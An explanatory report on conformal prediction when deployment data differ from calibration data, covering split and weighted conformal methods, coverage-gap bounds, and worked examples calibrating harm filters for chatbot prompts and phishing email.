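# Conformal prediction when deployment data differ from calibration data

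## Split conformal prediction and the assumption behind its guarantee

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns the scores of any trained model, good or bad, into sets of answers that contain the right answer with a probability the user chooses in advance. If the user chooses 90 per cent, the sets are small where the model separates the options well and larger where it does not. The same method can set the cut-off for a filter, such as a classifier that blocks chatbot requests that look dangerous. The chosen probability then controls how many harmless requests get through.

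The guarantee holds with small samples and for any model, but it assumes that the examples used to set the cut-off and those that arrive later are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability distribution is the same in any order. This assumption may fail for a deployed language model, because its users may well send a different mix of requests from the one its developers collected for testing.

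Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik introduced the idea in 1998 in *Learning by Transduction*. They attached a measure of confidence to each prediction of a support-vector machine, a type of classifier, assuming that all examples come independently from one distribution. Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer set out the general theory in 2005 in *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*, the first book on the subject.

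### The procedure

Conformal prediction has two main versions. Full conformal prediction retrains the model for every candidate answer, which is impractical for anything the size of a language model. Split conformal prediction trains the model once and holds back some labelled examples. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) remark in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that it is more common in practice because it is simpler and requires less computation.

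1. Fix the model. It must not change from here on, and the held-out examples must play no part in its training.
2. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that measures how badly the answer y to the input x fits the model's expectations. Higher means a worse fit.
3. Take n held-out labelled examples, the calibration set, and compute the score of each one with its true answer. This gives n numbers, S₁ to Sₙ.
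4. Choose a tolerated error rate α. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ and the brackets mean "round up".
5. For a new input x, keep every answer y whose score s(x, y) is at or below q.

The answers that remain after step 5 form the prediction set. Coverage is the probability that this set contains the true answer. The nominal level, 1 − α, is the coverage the user asked for.

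Suppose a language model answers multiple-choice questions and assigns a probability to each option. A natural score is one minus the option's probability. With 19 calibration questions and α = 0.1, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest of the 19 scores. If that score is 0.82, the set contains every option with a probability of at least 0.18. For a new question whose four options have probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05, the set contains the first two.

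The "+1" in the formula is needed to guarantee the target coverage. Without it, 20 calibration questions and α = 0.1 would give the 18th smallest score as the threshold, which covers the truth with a probability of only 18/21, or about 86 per cent, when no scores tie. The formula instead gives k = ⌈18.9⌉ = 19. If k exceeds the number of calibration examples, there is too little data for a useful result, and the method has to keep every possible answer. This happens with eight examples at α = 0.1, where k is nine. A tolerated error rate of 1 per cent needs at least 99 examples to avoid it.

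The guarantee holds for any score. Even a score that was pure noise would give 90 per cent coverage, because the set would include each answer, right or wrong, nine times in ten. A good model and a good score produce smaller sets.

### Why the guarantee holds

Let (Xₙ₊₁, Yₙ₊₁) be the new example, where Yₙ₊₁ is the true answer, and let Sₙ₊₁ be its score. We can't compute this score at deployment because Yₙ₊₁ is still unknown, but the proof only requires that the score exist. Assume for now that no two scores are equal.

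1. By step 5 of the procedure, the prediction set contains the true answer exactly when Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q.
2. The threshold q is the k-th smallest of the n calibration scores. So Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q exactly when fewer than k calibration scores lie below Sₙ₊₁, which is to say when Sₙ₊₁ ranks k-th or lower among all n+1 scores.
3. **If the n+1 examples are exchangeable, Sₙ₊₁ is equally likely to hold each rank from 1 to n+1.** The probability that it ranks k-th or lower is therefore k/(n+1).
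4. Since k is at least (n+1)(1−α), that probability is at least 1 − α.

With 19 calibration examples and α = 0.1, the last two lines give 18/20, exactly 90 per cent.

The first two lines hold for any data and the fourth is arithmetic, so only the third can fail at deployment. It requires exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration and test examples would not change their joint distribution. Someone shown the n+1 examples in shuffled order would have no grounds for guessing which one was new. If new prompts tend to score higher than calibration prompts, the new example is more likely to have a high rank, and k/(n+1) is no longer the right probability.

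The lower bound still holds when scores tie, because ties can only raise coverage. Without ties, coverage is exactly k/(n+1), which Angelopoulos and colleagues bound above by 1 − α + 1/(n+1). With 999 calibration examples and a nominal level of 90 per cent, coverage then cannot exceed 90.1 per cent. Because the procedure itself adds almost no excess coverage, very large prediction sets are a sign of a weak model or a poor score.

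The proof also shows why developers must fix the model before using the calibration data. Exchangeable examples give exchangeable scores because the same function scores every example, and that function was chosen without the calibration examples. If a developer compares two models on the calibration set, keeps the better one and calibrates it on the same examples, the guarantee no longer holds, even if the data are exchangeable.

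Independent draws from a single source are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool, even though they depend on one another. Randomly splitting a benchmark in two therefore produces exchangeable halves, whatever the benchmark contains. When researchers calibrate on one half and test on the other, coverage should be near the nominal level or above it. This result is a check on the code, but it provides no evidence about coverage on prompts from other sources.

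### A threshold for a filter

A filter gives each prompt a harm score and blocks prompts that score above a cut-off, rather than pruning a list of candidate answers. Split conformal prediction can set this cut-off by using only harmless prompts as the calibration set and the harm score as the nonconformity score. The filter then blocks a prompt if its score exceeds q.

The same proof applies to a filter if we replace "the set contains the true answer" with "the harmless prompt passes". Coverage is then the probability that a harmless prompt passes. For a new harmless prompt that is exchangeable with the calibration prompts, this probability is at least 1 − α, so the false-positive rate, the share of harmless prompts that the filter blocks, is at most α.

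*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) tested this on email, where the harmless class is legitimate mail and the other class mixes phishing with spam. The calibration set was 2,000 legitimate messages, with α = 0.01. This makes k 1,981, so a message triggers an intervention only if at most 19 of the 2,000 score as high or higher. On 3,911 other legitimate emails from the same corpus, the false-positive rate was 0.6 per cent with a fine-tuned BERT (a small language model), 0.8 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.1 per cent with GPT-4o. The usual method, tuning a cut-off on a validation set, gave 4.0 per cent for Claude with the same 1 per cent target.

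Recall, the share of unwanted mail that the filter catches, fell as a result. It dropped from 93.8 to 87.5 per cent for Claude and from 88.7 to 56.4 per cent for GPT-4o. Bista and colleagues consider GPT-4o's recall too low to deploy. The guarantee does not prevent such a drop, because the calibration set contains no unwanted mail and the proof does not cover it.

Tied scores made it worse. GPT-4o returned only ten distinct values across the whole corpus, so large blocks of emails shared a score. A fixed cut-off cannot split a block, so a rule that must keep false positives under 1 per cent has to let the whole block through if flagging it would exceed that limit. This is why the false-positive rate was only 0.1 per cent, well below what α allowed. Averaging three randomised runs of GPT-4o gave finer scores, and recall reached 73.2 per cent at a false-positive rate of 0.5 per cent. The gain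 came from the better score, since the calibration was equally valid before and after averaging.

Only harmless examples enter the calculation, so only they need to be exchangeable. If attackers rewrite their phishing emails, recall may collapse, but the bound on false positives still holds. The bound can fail if harmless traffic changes or if the calibration pool never resembled it. The pool may be unrepresentative from the start because an organisation learns that an email is harmless when a system clears it automatically, an analyst reviews it or a customer vouches for it, and each of these routes favours some kinds of mail over others.

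Bista and colleagues also deliberately violated the assumption by calibrating BERT on legitimate mail from the Enron archive and testing it on legitimate mail from SpamAssassin, another public collection. The target false-positive rate was 1 per cent. BERT's rate was 2.1 per cent, compared with 1.1 per cent when both sets came from SpamAssassin. With 801 test emails, that is about 17 blocked messages where the target allowed eight, so the exact figure deserves little weight. Claude's rate stayed under 1 per cent whichever collection was used for calibration and whichever for testing. A change of source can therefore push the false-positive rate above its target, but the size of the increase depends on whether the model scores the new data differently.

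### Coverage on average, by category and for one calibration set

"At least 90 per cent" is an average, and it matters what the average runs over.

Marginal coverage, which the rank argument proves, is coverage averaged over random draws of both the calibration set and the test example. Category-conditional coverage is coverage within each of a fixed set of categories, such as medical, legal and programming prompts. Training-conditional coverage is coverage for the calibration set actually drawn, averaged only over future test examples.

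Marginal coverage does not guarantee the same coverage within each category. Suppose 90 per cent of harmless prompts are everyday requests, of which 96 per cent pass the filter, and the other 10 per cent are medical, of which 36 per cent pass. Marginal coverage is 90 per cent, but the filter blocks 64 per cent of harmless medical prompts. The standard remedy is to set a separate threshold for each category.

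The guarantee also doesn't ensure the target coverage for a particular calibration set, but more calibration data reduces the variation between sets. If the draws are independent and the scores have no ties, coverage conditional on the calibration set (training-conditional coverage) follows a Beta distribution. Its mean is 1 − α and its variance is α(1−α)/(n+2), provided that (n+1)(1−α) is a whole number, where n is the number of calibration examples. Exchangeability alone is not enough for this result. With 19 calibration examples and α = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 6.5 percentage points, and roughly one calibration set in twelve gives coverage below 80 per cent. With 999 examples, the standard deviation drops to just under one point. The email experiments show similar variation in false-positive rates. With only 100 calibration emails, BERT's rate averaged 0.6 per cent with a standard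 deviation of 0.6 percentage points, so individual draws could exceed the 1 per cent target even though the average did not.

### Three ways for deployment data to differ

Exchangeability can fail in many ways, but most methods for handling these failures assume one of a few patterns. Each pattern describes how the joint distribution of inputs and answers changes between calibration and deployment. For a filter, the input is the prompt and the answer is whether it is actually harmful.

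**Covariate shift** means that the frequency of inputs changes while the relation between input and answer stays the same. For example, "How do I kill a Python process?" might make up one in ten thousand calibration prompts and one in fifty deployment prompts, but it is harmless in both.

**Label shift** means that the frequency of each answer changes while the kinds of inputs that go with each answer stay the same. After a wave of fraud, harmful requests such as "Write an email that gets people to reveal their bank password" might rise from 1 per cent of traffic to 10 per cent, while the wording of both harmful and harmless prompts stays much the same.

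**Conditional shift** means that the relation between input and answer changes. For example, the prompt "Explain how to pick a pin tumbler lock" counts as harmless under one usage policy and harmful under the next.

Some of these shifts damage the guarantee more than others. If a filter's threshold is calibrated only on harmless prompts, pure label shift does not affect its false-positive guarantee, because the harmless prompts keep their distribution and the proof does not depend on their share of the traffic. More generally, Angelopoulos and colleagues note that coverage within each label implies coverage under any label shift. Under covariate shift, the harmless prompts themselves can change, for example from recipe requests and cover letters to questions about killing computer processes. Their harm scores can then rise together, and calibrating on harmless prompts does not protect against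 this. If the change in prompt frequencies is known, a weighted threshold can restore the guarantee. Conditional shift is harder to handle, because a sample of new prompts without their correct labels may look exactly like the old ones.

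## How a change of data opens a coverage gap, and how to measure it

A prediction set covers the true answer, and a filter passes a harmless prompt, when the score is at or below the threshold q. A shift of any form therefore affects coverage only by changing the probability of such a score. Let F(q) be that probability for a calibration example and G(q) the probability for a deployment example. Coverage is then F(q) on the calibration data and G(q) on the deployment data. The second identity underlies the bounds in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026).

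The coverage gap is the nominal level minus the actual coverage, or 1 − α − G(q). With a large calibration set, F(q) is close to 1 − α, so the gap is close to F(q) − G(q).

A shift therefore lowers coverage only if more scores rise above the threshold than fall below it. Suppose a filter blocks prompts that score above 0.6, and harmless prompts that used to score around 0.1 now score around 0.4. Coverage has not changed, even though the old and new score distributions barely overlap. If instead a tenth of harmless prompts move from 0.55 to 0.65, coverage drops by ten percentage points, although most of the distribution looks the same.

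A change of data can also raise coverage. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) counts a rise as a gap too, by taking the absolute difference, because excess coverage means needlessly large prediction sets. The gap in this report is signed, so it is positive only when coverage falls short.

### A filter that meets more alarming-looking prompts

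In an invented example, a developer calibrates a filter on harmless prompts at a nominal level of 90 per cent. Eighty per cent of these prompts are ordinary ("Suggest a name for my cat") and 20 per cent look alarming ("How do I kill a Python process?"). The threshold lets through 95 per cent of the ordinary prompts and 70 per cent of the alarming-looking ones. A team of system administrators then uses the filter, and most of their harmless prompts look alarming.

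| Harmless prompts | Ordinary (95% pass) | Alarming-looking (70% pass) | Coverage | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 80% | 20% | 90% | 0 |
| Deployment | 30% | 70% | 77.5% | 12.5 points |
| A milder deployment | 90% | 10% | 92.5% | −2.5 points |

The false-positive rate in the second row is 22.5 per cent, more than double the 10 per cent the developer asked for, though neither the filter nor any single prompt's score has changed. Angelopoulos and colleagues illustrate the same mechanism with two groups, one of which scores lower than the other. If the low-scoring group is over-represented in the calibration data, the threshold will be too low for the deployment data.

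When only the mix changes, the gap is the change in the mix multiplied by the difference in pass rates. Here that is 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.70) = 0.125. The gap is large only if both factors are large. If the filter passed 90 per cent of both kinds of prompt, no change in the mix could open a gap.

### Bounds on the gap

Computing the exact gap requires G(q), which a developer usually does not know before deployment. The developer can bound the gap with less information. The standard bound uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

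The event that the score is at or below q has probability F(q) under one distribution and G(q) under the other, so F(q) − G(q) cannot exceed the total variation distance between the two score distributions. That distance cannot exceed the total variation distance between the two prompt distributions, because every event about scores is also an event about prompts.

In the running example, the share of ordinary prompts falls from 80 to 30 per cent, so the distance between the prompt distributions is 0.5. The bound allows a gap of up to 50 points, four times the real gap of 12.5 points. It is this large because it replaces the 0.25 in the exact formula with 1, which would be correct if the filter passed every ordinary prompt and blocked every alarming-looking one. Using the distance between the score distributions instead gives a bound between 12.5 and 50 points. The more the scores of the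 two kinds of prompt overlap, the lower this bound can be.

Xu and colleagues object that total variation doesn't take into account where the score distributions differ, while the coverage gap depends on their difference at the threshold. The Kolmogorov distance, which is the largest difference between F and G at any threshold, gives a tighter bound. Xu and colleagues also bound the gap by √(2LW), where L is the peak density of the calibration scores and W is the Wasserstein distance, which for scores is the area between the curves of F and G. W reflects how far scores move, and they reduce it during training. As a guarantee on coverage, the bound can be very loose. If every score rises by 0.02 and L is 5, the bound is √0.2, or about 45 percentage points.

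*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) instead bounds the gap averaged over every α from 0 to 1. The distances in the bound are easy to compute from samples because scores are one-dimensional. But the average gives as much weight to thresholds that block half of all harmless prompts as to the one a developer would use, so the gap at α = 0.1 can be serious even when the average is small. Prediction sets pose a further difficulty because G is the distribution of the true answers' scores, and unlabelled deployment data do not show which answers are true.

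### A theorem that needs no exchangeability

The bounds so far compare one calibration distribution with one deployment distribution, but real data may drift from day to day or depend on earlier data. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) proves a bound that holds for any joint distribution of the n calibration examples and the test example.

Their method gives each calibration example a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, chosen before seeing the data. The test example has weight 1. Dividing each weight by the total, 1 + w₁ + … + wₙ, gives shares w̃ᵢ that add up to one. The test score is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite. The threshold is the smallest value for which the shares of all scores at or below it add up to at least 1 − α. When all weights are 1, this is ordinary split conformal prediction.

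Let S be the list of all n+1 scores, and let Sⁱ be the same list after calibration example i and the test example trade places. Writing d for total variation distance, the theorem is:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σᵢ w̃ᵢ · d(S, Sⁱ)

The proof replaces the ranking argument with a swap.

1. Swap the test example with calibration example i. By the definition of total variation, this changes the probability of coverage by at most d(S, Sⁱ).
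2. Average over all the possible swaps, including no swap at all, using the shares w̃ᵢ as probabilities. The total loss is then at most the sum in the theorem.
3. After the swap, the score in the test position is a draw from the list with probabilities w̃ᵢ. By construction, at least 1 − α of the total share lies at or below the threshold, so the draw falls there with at least that probability.

If the data are exchangeable, every swap leaves the distribution unchanged, so the distances are zero. Fixed weights therefore preserve the usual coverage guarantee when there is no shift. Barber and colleagues also prove a matching upper bound on coverage for scores without ties, so a mild departure from exchangeability can produce only mild under-coverage or over-coverage. Without further assumptions, we can't tell in advance which will occur. Coverage tends to fall if answers become noisier over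 time and rise if they become less noisy.

In the running example, the theorem's guarantee is valid but weak. Before the swap, the chance of an ordinary prompt in calibration position i and an alarming-looking one in the test position is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. After the swap, it is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The difference, 0.5, is the total variation distance between the original and swapped lists of prompts, so the theorem guarantees coverage of about 40 per cent, while actual coverage is 77.5 per cent. A developer who knew only that the calibration and deployment distributions of a single prompt differ by 0.5 in total variation would have to use a general inequality from the same paper. For independent data, it limits the swap distance to at most 2 × 0.5 − 0.5² = 0.75, which lowers the guarantee to about 15 per cent.

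For text, the version of the bound that compares raw examples is likely to be even looser. A trivial difference between two collections of prompts can bring their total variation distance close to 1. This happens if every prompt in one collection ends with a full stop and almost none in the other do, even if the filter's scores ignore punctuation. This is why Barber and colleagues stress that their theorem applies to scores. A score is a one-dimensional summary that discards differences the model does not use.

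Changing the fixed weights does not help in the running example either. All the calibration prompts come from the same mix, so they are equally far from the deployment prompts and no subset deserves more weight. Shrinking every weight does shrink the bound, but only by giving more of the total weight to the infinite score, until the filter passes everything. This kind of shift needs weights that depend on the prompt, such as the likelihood ratio between deployment and calibration.

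Fixed weights are useful when some calibration examples are known to be closer to deployment than others, usually because they are more recent. A common choice is to multiply the weight by a factor ρ for each step back in time. If the distribution moves by at most ε in total variation per step, the coverage gap is at most 2ε/(1 − ρ), which is two points for ε = 0.0001 and ρ = 0.99. After an abrupt change k steps ago, the gap is at most ρᵏ. With the same ρ, this bound is 13 points after 200 steps and less than one point after 500. A smaller ρ reduces the weight of old data faster but leaves fewer examples with much influence on the threshold, which makes the threshold less stable.

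Barber and colleagues tried this on Australian electricity records from 1996 to 1999, predicting the power transferred between two states with 90 per cent intervals. Ordinary (full) conformal prediction covered 85.2 per cent of the true values, falling short mainly during a long stretch in the middle of the period, when the transfers were noisier. With ρ = 0.99, coverage was 89.0 per cent and the intervals were about 7 per cent wider.

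The same paper warns that its guarantee is meaningless when the distances are large, and that without further assumptions no method can ensure coverage for a test example that bears no resemblance to the calibration data. The bound is also additive, so a possible loss of two percentage points is tolerable at α = 0.1 but allows the error rate to triple at α = 0.01, from 1% to 3%. For a filter moving from ordinary instructions to a very different set of prompts, the theorem mostly explains why coverage may fail, and a developer has to measure the size of the loss.

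### Telling a gap from noise

A measured gap contains chance error from the calibration prompts and from the test prompts, even when there is no shift.

The calibration part is the variation in coverage between calibration sets, which follows a Beta distribution. For each calibration score Sᵢ, F(Sᵢ) is the share of the population that scores at or below it. If the scores are independent draws without ties, these shares are uniform between 0 and 1. The threshold is the k-th smallest calibration score, so its coverage is the k-th smallest of n such uniform numbers, which has a Beta(k, n+1−k) distribution. With n = 500 and α = 0.1, k is 451 and the standard deviation of coverage is about 1.3 percentage points.

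Using a limited number of test prompts adds a second error. Some over-refusal benchmarks, which are collections of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, contain only a few hundred prompts. With 250, the standard deviation of the measured pass rate is √(0.9 × 0.1/250), or 1.9 points. The two errors are independent, so their variances add, and the total standard deviation is √(1.3² + 1.9²) ≈ 2.3 points. About 95 per cent of measurements fall within two standard deviations of the mean. **A measured gap under roughly 4.5 points therefore can't be distinguished from noise**, but the running example's 12.5-point gap would be well outside that range.

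Adding test prompts solves only part of the problem. With 10,000 test prompts and the same 500 calibration prompts, the total standard deviation is still about 1.4 points. Detecting a one-point gap this way would take about 7,200 prompts in each set.

A better design tests one fixed threshold on two fresh samples, one from the calibration source and one from deployment. An unlucky calibration draw affects both results, so most of its effect cancels when one is subtracted from the other. With 2,000 prompts in each sample and pass rates near 90 per cent, a difference of two points is detectable. The cancellation is incomplete because the Beta distribution describes coverage only on unshifted data. If deployment scores are twice as dense around the threshold as calibration scores, an error of one point in coverage on calibration data becomes an error of about two points on deployment data.

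A developer may only want to know how the threshold now in use performs, whether or not a shift caused the problem. The effect of an unlucky calibration draw is then part of the performance to be measured, not noise. Zwart (2026), in *Conformal Tradeoffs*, recommends freezing the threshold and auditing it on a separate labelled sample. With the threshold fixed, the number of successes in the audit follows a binomial distribution, which gives exact confidence intervals. If 194 of 250 harmless deployment prompts pass, the 95 per cent interval for the pass rate runs from about 72 to 83 per cent. Zwart assumes that the audit sample is exchangeable with future data, so an audit on leftover calibration prompts cannot reveal a shift.

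Zwart also uses the Beta distribution to choose a stricter level in advance, so that the particular threshold in use reaches the target coverage with a stated probability. With 500 calibration prompts, taking the 462nd smallest score instead of the 451st gives at least 90 per cent coverage for more than 95 per cent of calibration draws. This protects against an unlucky calibration draw but was not designed for shift. The roughly two extra points of coverage would make little difference to the running example.

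### Splits, categories and set sizes

A single split of the data gives only one draw from all this variation, so a chance result can be mistaken for a real effect. Repeating the split many times shows the spread. But the splits reuse the same prompts, so dividing the spread by the square root of the number of splits makes the result look more certain than it is.

Repeated splits are most informative when compared with a control in which exchangeability holds by construction. For the electricity data, Barber and colleagues shuffled the records at random and ran the same method again. Coverage was 89.9 per cent, compared with 85.2 per cent in the original order. The code and records were identical, so the difference must come from the order of the data.

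Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, used matched splits in the same way to test a related guarantee, which limits the error rate among the inputs that a classifier agrees to answer. They simulated six groups of data and set the limit at 10 per cent, using a rule based on exact binomial bounds that was designed to exceed the limit in at most 10 per cent of calibration draws. When the calibration and test sets both mixed all six groups, the rule never exceeded the limit in 100 trials. When they calibrated on three groups and tested on the other three, it exceeded the limit in 27 of 100 trials (95 per cent confidence interval 19 to 37 per cent). The first result suggests that the change of groups caused these failures, rather than a faulty bound or a bug.

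Zhou and Wang traced such failures on real data to particular groups. One of their detectors was used to detect images from seven AI generators. At a single pooled threshold, fakes made up 0 to 2 per cent of accepted images for the two easiest generators and 23 to 30 per cent for two of the harder ones. At an error limit of 20 per cent, the rule failed in none of the trials whose test sets included at most one of the three hardest generators, in 21 per cent of those with two, and in all of those with three.

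Per-category results also let readers work out coverage for their own traffic. In the running example, the overall coverage of 90 per cent is of little use to the system administrators. If the report also gives pass rates of 95 per cent for ordinary prompts and 70 per cent for alarming-looking ones, they can calculate their coverage as 0.95 − 0.25p, where p is the share of their prompts that look alarming. This works only if the pass rate within each category stays the same. Each category also needs enough test prompts for a reliable estimate. If 50 of 250 test prompts look alarming, the standard deviation of their pass rate is about 6.5 percentage points.

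A report of coverage should also give set sizes, or for a filter the share of harmful prompts blocked, because a method that keeps every answer never has a coverage gap. Adding set size may still not be enough, since Zwart shows that rules with similar coverage can behave quite differently in use. For example, two rules for a yes-or-no question could both have 90 per cent coverage. The first always gives a single answer and is wrong one time in ten. The second returns "yes or no" for half of all questions, which is always correct but uninformative, so all its errors fall in the other half, where one answer in five is wrong.

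## Weighted conformal prediction when the shift is known

In the running example, alarming-looking prompts make up 20 per cent of the harmless calibration prompts and 70 per cent of the harmless prompts in deployment. A developer who knows both percentages can go beyond bounding the loss of coverage and weight each calibration prompt by how common its kind is in deployment relative to calibration. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed that this weighting restores the full marginal guarantee under covariate shift.

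The weight of an input x is the likelihood ratio w(x), its probability in deployment divided by its probability in calibration. This ratio is 0.30/0.80 = 0.375 for an ordinary prompt and 0.70/0.20 = 3.5 for an alarming-looking one.

### The weighted threshold

The model, the score and the calibration set are the same as in split conformal prediction. Only the threshold changes.

1. Compute the score Sᵢ and the weight w(Xᵢ) of each calibration example.
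2. For a new input x, compute w(x) and add it to the calibration weights. Call the total W.
3. Give each calibration score the share w(Xᵢ)/W. Place the new input's own share, w(x)/W, at +∞.
4. Take as the threshold the smallest value for which the shares of all scores at or below it add up to at least 1 − α.
5. Keep every answer whose score is at or below the threshold. A filter passes the prompt if its harm score is.

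Like the fixed-weight method of Barber and colleagues, this method places the new input's share of the total weight at +∞ because that input's score is unknown. But here the weights depend on the inputs.

Suppose there are 32 ordinary and 8 alarming-looking calibration prompts, α = 0.1, and the highest score belongs to an alarming-looking prompt. The calibration weights add up to 12 + 28 = 40. For a new alarming-looking prompt, W is 43.5 and the share at +∞ is 8 per cent. Excluding the highest calibration score as well would raise the excluded share to 16 per cent, over the 10 per cent allowed, so the threshold is the highest score. For a new ordinary prompt, W is 40.375 and the share at +∞ is 0.9 per cent. Excluding the highest score raises the excluded share to 9.6 per cent, which is within the limit, so the threshold drops to the second-highest score. The threshold therefore depends on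 the input, although the difference becomes negligible when the calibration set is large and no single weight dominates.

Multiplying all weights by a constant leaves the shares unchanged, so a developer needs to know the likelihood ratio only up to a constant. This helps with a filter, whose calibration set contains only harmless prompts. Strictly, its weights should compare harmless deployment prompts with harmless calibration prompts. Under covariate shift, a given prompt is as likely to be harmless as before, so the ratio for all traffic differs from this one only by a constant and gives the same shares.

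### Weighted exchangeability and the proof

The original proof relied on the new example being equally likely to hold any rank. Tibshirani and colleagues replace this with a weaker property. The examples Z₁, …, Zₙ₊₁ are **weighted exchangeable** if their joint density has the form

f(z₁, …, zₙ₊₁) = w₁(z₁) · w₂(z₂) · … · wₙ₊₁(zₙ₊₁) · g(z₁, …, zₙ₊₁),

where g does not depend on the order of its arguments. Any dependence on order must come from the weight functions wᵢ, which each look at one example. If they all equal 1, this is ordinary exchangeability.

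Independent examples under covariate shift have this form. A calibration example has density p(x)p(y|x), and the new one has density q(x)p(y|x), which equals w(x) · p(x)p(y|x). The weight function is therefore 1 for every calibration example and w for the new one.

The proof of coverage asks which of the n+1 examples is the new one. Assume for simplicity that no scores tie.

1. Someone sees all n+1 examples in a bag, without their order. Under ordinary exchangeability, each has a probability of 1/(n+1) of being the new one.
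2. Under covariate shift, an arrangement with example i in the new position has a density proportional to w(xᵢ), because every other factor is the same for all arrangements. Example i is therefore the new one with probability w(xᵢ) divided by the sum of all n+1 weights, which is exactly its share in the algorithm.
3. Given the bag, the new score is thus a random draw from the n+1 scores with those shares as probabilities. It falls at or below their weighted (1 − α)-quantile with a probability of at least 1 − α.
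4. The algorithm can't use the new score, so it moves that score's share to +∞. This doesn't affect whether the new score is covered. If the score was above the quantile, moving it higher leaves the quantile where it was. If it was at or below, the quantile can only rise.
5. The bound holds for every bag, so it also holds on average.

Step 2 is easy to check with one calibration prompt and one new prompt. The probability that the calibration prompt is ordinary and the new one is alarming-looking is 0.56, and the probability of the reverse is 0.06. If the bag contains one of each, the alarming-looking prompt is the new one with probability 0.56/0.62, or about 90 per cent. The weights give the same answer, 3.5/3.875.

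The argument requires that the weights be correct, that the relation between input and answer be the same in calibration and deployment, and that every kind of input that can occur in deployment have a positive probability in calibration. The last condition is necessary because no weight can represent a kind of prompt that the calibration source never produces.

When no scores tie, the coverage of ordinary split conformal prediction exceeds the nominal level by at most 1/(n+1). Tibshirani and colleagues note that the weighted version has no comparable upper bound without conditions on the weights, because the excess can be as large as the largest single share of the total weight. In the running example, with 1,000 calibration prompts, that share is about a third of a percentage point. It would be about seven percentage points if alarming-looking prompts made up only 1 per cent of the calibration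 data.

### The running example with weights

Weighting raises the threshold enough to bring coverage on the deployment mix from 77.5 per cent back to 90 per cent. The pass rate might rise from 95 to 98 per cent for ordinary prompts and from 70 to 86.6 per cent for alarming-looking ones, which gives an overall coverage of 0.3 × 0.98 + 0.7 × 0.866 ≈ 0.90.

The filter still blocks more than 13 per cent of harmless prompts that look alarming, but only 2 per cent of ordinary ones. The restored guarantee allows this difference because it is marginal. The higher threshold also lets more harmful prompts through.

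The weighted threshold is also specific to one mix of harmless prompts. If alarming-looking prompts later rose from 70 to 90 per cent of harmless traffic, the same threshold would cover 87.7 per cent of that traffic. If they fell back to 20 per cent, it would cover 95.7 per cent and pass more harmful prompts than necessary.

Two numbers are enough to describe the shift between the two collections of text because the example assumes that only the mix changes and that the prompts within each kind keep their distribution. The likelihood ratio of a whole prompt then equals the ratio for its kind. Tibshirani and colleagues describe the same shortcut for a hospital that wants prediction intervals for its patients from a second hospital's data. For privacy, the first hospital withholds one sensitive yes-or-no attribute of each patient and reports only the proportion with that attribute. If the other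 measured characteristics have the same distribution given the attribute at both hospitals, the second hospital needs only that proportion to compute the weights. The corresponding assumption is strong for a filter, because alarming-looking prompts from system administrators may well differ from those in a general instruction dataset.

### Effective sample size and infinite thresholds

Weighting makes the threshold depend mostly on the examples with large weights, which may be few. A common rule of thumb for the number of equally weighted examples that would carry as much information is

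effective sample size = (Σ w(Xᵢ))² / Σ w(Xᵢ)².

The effective sample size equals n when all the weights are equal. With 800 ordinary and 200 alarming-looking prompts, the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to 2,562.5, so the effective sample size is about 390. The developer's 1,000 prompts therefore give roughly the same precision as 390 equally weighted ones.

The loss grows quickly when calibration data contain few of the prompts that are common in deployment. If only 10 of the 1,000 calibration prompts looked alarming, each would have a weight of 70, and the effective sample size would be about 20. Coverage would then vary between calibration sets about as much as with 19 unweighted examples, where the standard deviation is 6.5 percentage points. Adding ordinary prompts would barely help, so the developer would need more alarming-looking ones.

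With very small samples, the method may stop filtering some prompts. Suppose there are 16 ordinary calibration prompts with a total weight of 6 and 4 alarming-looking ones with a total weight of 14. A new alarming-looking prompt has a weight of 3.5, so its share of the total is 3.5/23.5 = 0.149. This exceeds α = 0.1, so the calibration scores carry less than 90 per cent of the weight and the threshold is infinite. The filter then passes every alarming-looking prompt, including the harmful ones, so it is useless on the prompts it was built for even though coverage is valid. A new ordinary prompt has a share of only 0.375/20.375 = 0.018, so its threshold remains finite.

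The threshold is finite only if the calibration weights add up to at least (1 − α)/α times the new input's weight. At α = 0.1 that factor is nine, so for an alarming-looking prompt the calibration weights must total at least 31.5, which takes about 32 calibration prompts in the original mix. Even a large calibration set can give an infinite threshold. If 1,000 prompts are drawn from a source where 1 per cent look alarming, the sample contains four or fewer such prompts about 3 per cent of the time, and the threshold for a new alarming-looking prompt is then infinite.

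### The airfoil experiment

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, predicting the sound pressure level from five variables, such as frequency and angle of attack. In each of 5,000 trials, they split the data at random, using a quarter to fit a linear regression, a quarter for calibration and half for testing. They then created a shifted test set by resampling the test half with probabilities proportional to exp(−x₁ + x₅), where x₁ is the logarithm of the frequency and x₅ measures the thickness of the air layer along the wing. The scatter of the measurements varied with these two variables, so shifting them was likely to affect coverage.

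| Test data | Weights | Average coverage (nominal 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | none | 90.2% |
| Shifted | none | 82.2% |
| Shifted | true likelihood ratio | 90.8% |

Weighting closed the gap of almost eight points, but coverage varied more from trial to trial than it had without shift. To find out why, Tibshirani and colleagues ran ordinary conformal prediction on the unshifted test data, using only as many calibration points as the effective sample size in each trial. The spread in coverage closely matched that of the weighted method, so the smaller effective sample explained the extra variation. The weighted intervals were also longer than unweighted intervals with the same effective sample size. They attribute this to the regression, which they had fitted to unshifted data and did not adjust.

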